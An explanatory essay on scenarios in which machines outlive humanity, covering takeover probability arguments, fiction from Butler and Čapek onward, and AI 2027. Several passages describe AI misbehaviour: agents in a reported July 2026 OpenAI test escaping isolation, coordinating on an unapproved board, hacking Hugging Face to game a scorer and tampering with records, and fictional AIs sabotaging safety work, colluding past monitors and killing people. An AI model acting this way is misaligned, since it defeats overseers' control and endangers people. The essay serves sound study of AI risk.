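# Robots after human extinction: how the scenarios work and why they are discussed

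## What the scenarios say and the steps they depend on

If every human died tomorrow, the remaining robots and AI systems would soon stop working. People run and repair the power stations that supply data centres, mine the raw materials, make the chips and replace the robots' worn-out motors. Scenarios about robots after human extinction are set at a later date, when machines do all of this themselves and continue after the last person dies.

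In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, argued in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague a target to forecast. She proposed forecasting when AI would become self-sufficient instead, meaning that AI systems, with their robots, power plants, mines and factories, could keep copying themselves if every human died. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would lose its power supply. The question also reveals disagreements that vaguer ones hide. When Cotra debated it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she gave better-than-even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years. Lee gave less than 10% within twenty, and his median guess was fifty years.

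### Four families of scenario

In the simplest scenarios, machines outlast a catastrophe they did not cause. In Cotra's own test case, a super-plague kills everyone in early 2036 and the machines carry on. In the violent scenarios familiar from films, machines kill people and then carry on. In slower scenarios, machines displace people gradually and without violence. Firms and governments pass one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people have no say left or dwindle away. People may also hand over to machines willingly, some of them because they think replacement by machines could be acceptable or good, a view known as successionism.

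These scenarios can overlap. A gradual displacement could turn violent near its end, and a war between states could kill people whom no AI had set out to harm. It is still useful to consider them separately, because evidence against one may not count against another. For example, proof that no AI could ever win a fight against humanity would have no bearing on the plague scenario.

### The terms

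Most of the violent scenarios begin with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. For example, an assistant asked to clear an overflowing inbox may delete every message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, describes a laboratory case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned to reach a location, but its behaviour looked exactly like coin-collecting until the researchers moved the coin.

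*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill has lost control of the car, though nobody else has taken the wheel. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can likewise lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Official definitions vary in strictness. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and one runaway program might satisfy that. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone.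 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) expects such cases to vary in severity, from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

An *AI takeover* goes further, with AI systems gaining decisive power over the world's affairs against the will of humans. Humans may survive and even live in comfort, but if they permanently lose influence over the future, they have suffered *disempowerment*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution runs it. By the same reasoning, many competing AI systems could exclude humans as thoroughly as one dominant system could.

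*Human extinction* is a stricter condition than any of these because it requires that no human is left alive. The collapse of civilisation would not count if anyone survived. Similarly, a language with nine elderly speakers is endangered, but it is not extinct until the last of them dies.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but cannot diagnose a rash. A single superintelligence would outdo the best mathematician, negotiator and doctor. Takeover scenarios often include a superintelligence but do not require one.

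### Two meanings of "repurposed"

In many of these stories, robots are "repurposed" once people are gone, which can mean two different things. One is that a robot gets a new controller. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI could control automated factories, vehicles, drones and electrical grids more easily than infrastructure that needs human hands, and that general-purpose robots would be especially useful to it. The AI would seize these systems largely by hacking, and its success would depend on the defences that existed by then.

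A robot can also change jobs. A parcel-delivery robot, for example, could replace pumps in a power station if it had suitable hands, tools, spare parts, and software that could handle pumps. Hijacking a robot does not give it these things, and owners can reassign their robots without any hijacking whenever it is profitable. A world without people would need such reassignment on an enormous scale, with robots built for human customers switching to the upkeep and growth of the machines themselves.

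### The chain behind the violent version

For machines to kill people and carry on, an AI must act against people, have the means to prevail, kill everyone rather than most, be able to run without human labour, and have a reason to continue. A team at RAND, an American think tank, produced a similar list when it studied how AI might exterminate humanity. One of its members reported in Scientific American that the AI would need four things: an objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail.

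RAND's first requirement, that an AI have human extinction as its objective, is probably too strict. An AI can act against people without that objective, much as a road builder can destroy an anthill without wanting to kill ants. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways this could start: someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control, or the system is misaligned. Carlsmith explains why a misaligned system might seek power. Power is useful for almost any objective, so an agent that plans well has an incentive to gain it.

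An AI system that sought power would still face major obstacles to getting it. Carlsmith's list includes improving cybersecurity, chip factories that cost billions, research and manufacturing sites too conspicuous to hide, and defenders with AI systems of their own. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues, however, that AI systems of only roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The following summer, AI agents in a test at OpenAI got onto the internet and spent days hacking another company's servers. This is a more serious sign than the laboratory cases in the report, though still very far from defeating a government.

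Killing everyone is harder than killing most people. Some people live on remote islands or in Antarctic bases, and the RAND team held that even after society had started to collapse, the AI would need to take further action to kill the survivors. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the AI would have billions of years to do this, because humans who had lost control would probably never regain it. This reasonably answers the objection that scattered survivors are hard to find, but it assumes that the AI no longer needs human labour, since an AI can only wait if it can keep its own machinery running. It also doesn't explain why the AI would want to kill the survivors. A commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and put the chance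 that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Those deaths could happen even if the AI had no wish to kill, because industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can take takeover seriously and still doubt that everybody dies.

An AI that plans ahead would make sure it could run without human labour before it started killing people. One that misjudged its dependence on people, or had no objective that required its own survival, might cause extinction anyway, and then the machines would stop too. An AI could also take over without causing extinction and keep people as workers. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could securely control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which humans with cameras and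 earpieces do what an AI tells them. Cotra suggested that a thousand such workers might be enough, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

The remaining condition, which is not on RAND's list, is a reason to continue. The mines and factories will keep running only if a goal outlasts the people who set it. A system that sought only human approval would have nobody left to please, but one that sought ever more digits of pi would need power and chips indefinitely, even though the goal was pointless. Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence would correct a bad objective, and gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess, which would not come to see the merit of winning if it were made smarter.

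### How the probabilities multiply

Because every condition has to hold, the probability of the whole chain is a product. Each factor is the probability of one step on the assumption that all the earlier steps have already happened. With the letters A to E for the five conditions in order, and a vertical bar for "given":

P(all five) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) × P(E | A, B, C, D)

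Suppose, using invented round numbers, that AI acts against people in 50 of 100 futures that contain very capable AI. It has the means to prevail in 40% of those 50, which leaves 20. It kills everyone in half of the 20, and in half of the remaining 10 it can run without human labour. In 80% of the last 5 it also has a reason to continue, which leaves 4. The full scenario therefore has a 4% chance, although no step has a chance below 40%.

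The question of whether AI can run without human labour applies here only to the ten futures in which an AI has already defeated humanity and killed everyone. An AI able to do that is more likely than most to have secured its electricity first. Someone who forgets this "given" and considers the question on its own might answer 10%. Using 10% instead of the 50% above would lower the final figure from 4% to 0.8%.

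Carlsmith used this method on a related argument with six premises. He gave 65% to the claim that the relevant AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070, then 80% to strong incentives to build them, then 40% to the claim that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Multiplying those three gives about 21%, and multiplying all six gives roughly 5%. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His argument ends at permanent disempowerment, so an estimate for extinction needs another factor for the step from disempowerment to extinction.

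He also warned that this method can make the result too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that skips some of the premises. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this downward bias, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, and its opposite. If five steps each have a true chance of 80%, the chance of all five is 33%, but a cautious estimate of 60% for each step gives only 8%. In the other direction, someone might list ten mutually exclusive routes to extinction and give each 5% where 1% would be right, which makes the total 50% instead of 10%.

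So the 4% above should carry no weight as a forecast. The exercise is more useful for finding disagreements. Cotra and Lee disagree about human labour, while RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory disagree about whether an AI could reach the last survivors.

### What the other families do without

If a plague causes the extinction, the machines need neither a motive to attack humans nor the ability to defeat them. The plague must still kill everyone, and the machines must be able to run without human labour and have a reason to continue. The timing depends on luck, because a natural catastrophe may come decades before the machines can survive it, whereas a hostile AI could wait until it was self-sufficient. The catastrophe must also leave the machinery intact, as a virus would but a nuclear war might not.

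Gradual displacement requires no hostile act and therefore no contest of strength. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the process passive loss of control, in which AI spreads so widely that people rely on it too heavily for decisions and other important functions, and gradually lose control. The natural endpoint is disempowerment, and extinction requires a further step, such as people losing access to land and food. Machines that can operate without human labour matter from early on in these scenarios because they displace people. The machines may continue after extinction simply because the automated operations of companies and governments keep running.

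A willing handover doesn't require misalignment either, because the machines would be doing what people had asked. Extinction would follow only if people also chose to die out, or if the machines later let them die out. Carlsmith considers an imposed loss of power a catastrophe, but allows that sharing power with AI may be right if humanity chooses it deliberately and with full knowledge. Humanity seldom makes choices as a whole, though. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some people might direct AI systems to undermine human control because they want humans to have less of it. That handover would be a takeover for everyone who had not agreed to it, and its backers would need the means to prevail over them after all.

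## Machines that outlive people in fiction

For about a century, storytellers have imagined machines that keep running after humanity dies out, usually without explaining who repairs them. Samuel Butler, the first writer to take up the subject in earnest, was more careful. In June 1863, Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

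Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need human servants. People would have to feed and repair them, make new machines from dead ones and, above all, build their young. If mankind ceased, he wrote, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse" than people would be if every animal around them died. An AI that kept people alive as workers after a takeover would depend on them in the same way. Butler wavered over how long this dependence would last. He first wrote that people would always build the machines, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people had every interest in helping them do so. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

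Samuel Butler returned to the problem in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machines after reading a treatise against them. The chapters titled *The Book of the Machines* reproduce this treatise, whose imaginary author fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He notices that machines still need people as working parts. For example, when one engine whistles and another backs away, a driver has to hear the warning. He also claims that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system.

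*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, explains that Butler had moved from single machines to groups of them. Other machines make most of a steam engine's parts, and Butler thought this counted as reproduction, just as a flower's does when it needs a bee. The comparison also weakens his case, because a flower that depends on bees dies out without them, and the factories of 1872 depended on people. Butler conceded in *Erewhon* that machines had no more than "the germ of a true reproductive system at present".

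### Rossum's formula

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Czech in 1920, introduced the word "robot" into English, and it pays more attention to upkeep than most later fiction about robots. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the robots are made of artificial flesh. The factory mixes paste for a thousand of them at a time and makes their nerves and veins in a spinning mill. A robot costs $150 and does the work of two and a half men, and the best last about twenty years. The company's physiologist, Dr Gall, is adding pain nerves, because a robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine and break its fingers.

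Robots do almost all the work on the factory's island, including the clerical work, under a handful of human managers. The managers keep the recipe for the living material to themselves. The inventor, old Rossum, wrote it down, and nobody has memorised it. Ten years later, women have stopped having children, European governments have trained robots as soldiers, and the robots revolt. Their manifesto orders them to kill everyone, "Save factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials", and then go back to work. These orders are fairly sensible for a world without people because they preserve the whole supply chain.

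The besieged managers vote to trade Rossum's manuscript for safe passage, since the robots cannot make more of themselves without it. They learn that Helena, the general manager's wife, burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory so that people would have children again. Gall can't reconstruct the formula from memory. The robots storm the house and spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

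A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal, are running nine million spindles day and night, and have no room left for their goods. But eight million robots have died, and the machines that should replace them produce only shapeless clods. In another translation, quoted in a commentary on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a robot complains, "The only thing we cannot produce is Robots". The robots expect to die out within twenty years. They offer Alquist the earth in return for the formula, but he never knew it.

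Čapek's figures are surprisingly consistent. If eight million robots die each year and each lasts twenty years, there are about 160 million of them, or more if production has been growing and most of them are young. Earlier in the play, the business manager calculates that Gall has altered one robot in every million, and Gall says he altered a few hundred, which implies a few hundred million in all.

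These robots meet the first three conditions of the violent scenario, since they turn on people, defeat them and kill virtually everyone. They don't meet the fourth, the ability to run without human labour, because they have plenty of workers, coal and factories but don't know how to make more robots. Taylor and Dorin compare the manuscript to the robots' DNA, and they find that Čapek was the only writer in their survey who seriously considered human control over robot reproduction. His managers expect the robots to surrender once they discover their dependence on humans, but the robots discover it only after killing everyone who could help them. It is also too convenient that the knowledge is on a single sheet of paper. A real industry's know-how is spread across thousands of people, manuals and suppliers, so nobody could destroy it in one fire and a robot army couldn't seize it in one raid.

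The robots' reason to continue is also weak. When Alquist asks who all the coal and cloth are for, their leader Radius answers that they had thought it was for future generations. Čapek saves them with a love story in which two robots each offer to die in place of the other, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. The robots have just told him that they are sterile, so it would take a miracle for the pair to have children.

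### Hopes and fears before computers

Much of what people now hope or fear from AI was in print before anyone had built an electronic computer. Taylor and Dorin review works from the 1860s to the 1950s and find that the most common theme is the fear that machines would displace humans as the dominant intelligent species. The fear that humans would decline is almost as common. In *Erewhon*, Butler worried that people would weaken over the generations if machines looked after them too well, and George Eliot raised the same possibility in 1879, along with mass unemployment. Other writers focused on human servitude to machines. In a 1933 magazine story, robots from another planet laugh at humans for thinking themselves the masters of machines that they feed, tend and improve every year.

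The machines in these stories could also improve themselves. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, told a Cambridge debating club about a machine that might build others like itself, with slight variations. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest, so natural selection would act on them. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines that no longer need people to service them begin designing their own offspring, and Wright treats their takeover as the next stage of evolution.

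The hopes are just as old. In 1865 Butler tried out the opposite view to the one in his first letter, describing machines as extensions of the human body that would make people stronger and cleverer. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), people and machines live as partners until invaders from another solar system wipe out the people. The last two humans console themselves that the machines, as "the children of men", will carry on. Campbell made this early form of successionism easy to accept by having the invaders, rather than the machines, kill the people.

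Taylor and Dorin add that none of the writers who imagined a friendly partnership, except perhaps Marshall, seems wholly convinced by it. They searched mainly in English and acknowledge that the writers they found, mostly young white men, may have leaned towards dystopia. Their history therefore shows that these ideas are old, but not how widely people held them.

### Machines that run down

In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automated house in California goes on cooking breakfast and running baths after an atomic blast has killed the family and burned their shadows onto an outside wall. The story has no revolt and no robot characters, though small robot mice clean the floors. One night a falling bough breaks a window and spills cleaning solvent over the stove, starting a fire. The sprinklers come on but soon stop, because days of filling unused baths have emptied the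 reserve tank. By morning only one wall is standing, and a recorded voice in it repeats the date.

Bradbury's house can clean, cook and fight a fire for a while, but it can't refill its own tank or mend a window. Each of its routines depends on somebody outside restocking the house. The story's one large gap is that Bradbury doesn't explain where the electricity comes from. A power station in a ruined city would probably have failed well before the water ran out.

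Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) stretches the same decline over seven centuries. People have left an Earth covered in rubbish, and only one of the robots they assigned to clean it up still works. It recharges from sunlight and replaces its worn treads with those of a dead unit. Scavenging can keep one robot going for a very long time, but the factories that made the parts have closed, so the number of working robots can only fall. Humans are not extinct in the film. They live on a spaceship where other robots serve them, and they return to Earth at the end.

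### Factories that reproduce

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) describes machines that have their own factories. The Soviet Union has almost won a war when its opponents release "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades. Automatic underground factories, which once made atomic projectiles, build the claws. At first, technicians on the Moon supply better designs. By the time the story opens, the claws repair themselves and the factories are too dangerous for people to approach. New types that the soldiers have never seen keep appearing.

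The makers lose control of this weapon gradually, as each improvement removes another reason for a human to be present. According to Taylor and Dorin, the machines eventually design their own successors, including robots that pass for human. Dick gives little detail about the factories. He describes automatic machinery stamping out claws, but in that passage he doesn't mention where it gets metal or power.

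He filled that gap two years later in "Autofac". The automatic factories in this story went underground to keep people supplied during a war, and they continue to mine, manufacture and deliver long after the survivors want them to stop. The factories aren't hostile, but they are using up the planet's raw materials because their instructions have no end. The survivors work out that the factories are short of tungsten and pile some up where two factories will compete for it. The two go to war over the metal and appear to wreck each other. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the story ends with the seeds of new self-reproducing factories launching into space.

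"Autofac" comes closer than the other stories to depicting a self-sufficient industry, because its factories find their own ore and make their own replacements. They also have a believable weakness, since a factory that can build almost everything may still stop if it lacks one metal.

### Two film wars and a tour of the ruins

In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. A soldier explains that the machines hunting the survivors come from automated factories, but the film includes almost nothing else about how the machines are maintained. He also says that they kept some prisoners alive to load bodies, so even Skynet uses a little human labour. Its factories have to produce complex robots for decades, after a nuclear war and under attack from human fighters. Any machine that could manage this would have solved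 the hardest part of surviving without people.

*The Matrix* (1999) at least gives its machines a power source. Humans have blackened the sky to deprive the machines of sunlight, so the machines keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies. This would yield very little electricity. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 97 watts and can't give out more than that for long. Nearly all of it leaves as heat at body temperature. A perfect heat engine between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn only about 5% of that heat into electricity, or roughly five watts. The machines could get more electricity by burning the food. The film also mentions a form of fusion, which would make the people unnecessary.

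Unlike either film, the two "Three Robots" episodes of the Netflix series *Love, Death & Robots* describe a world after human extinction. Both are comedies in which three robots visit the ruins as tourists. Theme Ontology's *Three Robots* summarises the second episode, in which the robots tour the refuges where different classes of people tried to survive. Survivalists overhunted their food and fought over what was left. A fungus ruined the crops in a government bunker, and the officials ate one another. On a luxury oil rig, the rich relied so heavily on AI that it overthrew them.

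Most of these are supply failures, and the writers worked them out with some care. They were much less careful with the robots, who travel from site to site in good repair even though the plot includes no mechanic or factory. The episodes also leave it unclear whether war, ecological collapse or the robot uprising wiped out humanity. The cause hardly matters for the jokes, but the robots' supply of spare parts would depend on it.

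### What stories add and leave out

Fiction most often adds a human motive to these scenarios. In Čapek's R.U.R., Alquist asks the robots why they killed everyone, and Radius replies that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings" and tells him to read history. The supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) hates people so much that it keeps five alive to torture. An AI pursuing a badly chosen goal would not need such feelings, and some writers recognized this early. The factories in "Autofac" are following their orders, and the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), instructed to guard people from harm, end up forbidding them to do almost anything.

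Writers also like a long war, because a plot needs opponents who can both still win. Machines that plan ahead would be unlikely to start such a war, since they could wait until they were strong enough to win quickly. A long war is more plausible if the machines blunder into it or were built to fight one, as in "Second Variety".

Stories about machines that outlive people usually leave out supply chains and spare parts, probably because audiences find battles more entertaining than parts shortages. Some of the exceptions are older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in the care of a worldwide Machine with a "mending apparatus" that repairs everything else. When the apparatus itself breaks down, nothing can repair it. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), set after humanity has died out, robots try to build more of their kind before they corrode,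 but fail.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed space colonies in a 1929 work of speculative nonfiction. Taylor and Dorin describe his plan for hollow globes, about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would repair their own skins after meteorite strikes, capture passing rock for raw material, live on sunlight and build more globes. Bernal insisted that they recycle all their waste, because they could not draw on Earth to replace what they lost. His globes had human crews, but a colony of machines with nobody to resupply it would face the same constraint.

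## From loss of control to human extinction

Researchers who worry about an AI takeover start from Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on helps too, since a system that is switched off can't pursue its goal. Unlike most storytellers, these researchers don't assume that the machines hate people or want to be free.

### Power as a means

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a chain of bakeries and tells it to raise profits. A bigger budget and access to the suppliers' accounts would help. If the managers planned to replace the system with one that would earn less, the current system could protect profits by stopping them. It could seek the budget, the access and its own survival only because each would help it raise profits.

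Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this reasoning, but only under certain conditions. They argue that whether a capable AI seeks power or resists shutdown depends on its objective and constraints. A program that answers one question and stops has no use for a bigger budget. The reasoning applies to a system that plans far ahead for a goal that more power would serve, and that can identify a better way to get power than asking for it.

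An AI that sought power would be less worrying if it did so for exactly the purposes people intended, but developers can't simply write a purpose into today's systems. They reward certain behaviour, and a system may earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example, a program that was supposed to race a boat round a course but instead collected the same targets repeatedly.

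A system that plans ahead would also consider the risk of getting caught. While people can still stop it easily, the same reasoning that would lead it to seize power would also lead it to behave well, since it could lose everything in a failed attempt. This makes the argument hard to test, because a patient misaligned system would behave like a trustworthy one until it had a good chance of succeeding.

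### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith turned this reasoning into an argument with six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what power would get them. The premises, with the conditional probability he gave each, are:

1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 (65%).
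2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
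6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, at least doubling it. Greater confidence that the technology will arrive can't explain the whole increase, because raising the first premise from 65% to 95% brings the product only to 7.5%. To pass 10%, the third premise would also have to rise from 40% to about 55%. Rapid AI progress would therefore justify doubling the estimate only if it also made the later premises more likely.

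Some critics think the number is too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Others think it is too high because the usefulness of power is far from enough to show that real systems would seek it on a scale that could disempower humanity. The Sienickis' conditions support this second objection, which applies mainly to the third and fourth premises. The fifth premise depends on how well people, and the AI systems working for them, could fight back.

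The Sienickis also object to treating any single chain as the whole risk. Carlsmith's argument and his 5% estimate cover AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. Neither includes people who use an obedient AI to do harm, or companies and states that drop precautions to keep up with rivals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers and meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. The agents got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

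Many of the agents had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They did not act out of malice. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but days of hacking did not improve their scores. They suspected that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI says its version made no such check.

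These incidents are evidence for the argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. Nobody had trained these agents to break into companies, but doing so looked useful for a goal as trivial as a test score.

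The incident also involved ordinary human failures. OpenAI had not given these tests the safeguards that protect its public products. It estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

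This was arguably a loss of control by the EU's loose definition, because OpenAI was not reliably directing the agents for more than a week. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI was able to stop the runs. The company also locked away the main model involved and paused some of its other training.

The agents were also a long way from a takeover. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of the activity METR studied died down when their runs ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents tampered with records of their own work but only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied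 heavily on AI agents to read the records, so they may have missed things. They also covered only the period up to 13 July, while OpenAI says its own systems remained under attack until 19 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the company, and later of the governments and armies that depended on its AI.

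Her "50%" describes how large the jump in behaviour felt to her, not a measurement. The remaining steps are also different in kind. The July agents found weaknesses in software, whereas the later stages of Cotra's story require a company to hand over its operations, and governments to depend on the result, without anyone noticing what has happened. People would have many chances to stop it. Her strongest point is that these agents were hardly trying to hide from humans, because they were worried about the scorer. Equally capable agents with a reason to fear human investigators might leave far less evidence.

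### A scenario that goes all the way

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario with two endings. Everyone dies in the "race" ending, while in the other ending, people slow AI development and stay in control.

The endings diverge in October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, depends on an AI called Agent-4 to do its research and run its cybersecurity. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to make it safe, and someone leaks their memo to the press. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's quick fixes remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem.

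Agent-4's main job is to design its successor. With 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed, it builds Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain uses three older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but two are too weak to understand what it does and the third, Agent-4, is on its side.

Agent-5 takes over through office politics. It gives excellent advice, does favours, learns what would worry the committee and hides those things from it. Within months it is advising senior politicians and officers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say this part of the story would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. In their account, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a realistic chance of controlling their own future.

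OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but few object because governments are rich and generous. DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned in its own way, understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a secret agreement with it. Each AI then warns its own country's military about the other side's terrifying weapons.

To arm faster, both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. The model is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Existing factories make robots, which help build better factories, which make more robots. Human workers do much of the early construction, following Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month and using most of their capacity to build more capacity.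 Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow even faster.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. Most people have no useful work and live on a luxurious basic income. Doctors can cure most diseases. People become more trusting with every week that passes without treachery, and Consensus-1 keeps waiting because delay improves its odds.

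By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 the machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun. On Earth, among the laboratories and data centres, engineered creatures that resemble people sit in offices and approve of everything they see, which satisfies some of Agent-4's leftover drives.

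Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare writing the later part of this story to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to its details. The order of events is more instructive. Consensus-1 has a working robot economy before it kills anybody, so it avoids the mistake of Čapek's robots. People provide nearly everything the AI needs to reach that point, including factories, money, labour and permission, and they could have refused until about the end of 2027.

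Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, Agent-4 deliberately deceives its makers for months, in pursuit of a goal that lasts from one model to the next. The July agents did pass unfinished projects on to newcomers, but those projects were about beating a test.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet in the same scenario, people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

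Buterin analyzes the biological attack in most detail. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, from spreading. For measles, this is true only near the top of the range. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so after a tenfold reduction each case would still infect more than one other person. An engineered disease could also be worse than measles.

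He claims that people need only make a clean victory unlikely for the AI, though he does not expect them to win such a war cleanly themselves. An AI that already had a powerful position would risk losing it in an attack that partly failed, and that risk might deter it from attacking at all.

Buterin acknowledges that this defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He is optimistic about preventing such hacking, because developers with powerful AI could find the flaws in their own software before releasing it. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and nearly as capable as the manipulator.

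By 2030 in the race ending, these conditions no longer hold, because Consensus-1 runs the security systems and has captured governments and the media. So Buterin's reply works better as an argument about 2027 and 2028, when defenders could still have built something independent, than about the final attack. It also depends on the second-strongest AI siding with people, but in the scenario that AI is DeepCent's, and it joins the plot.

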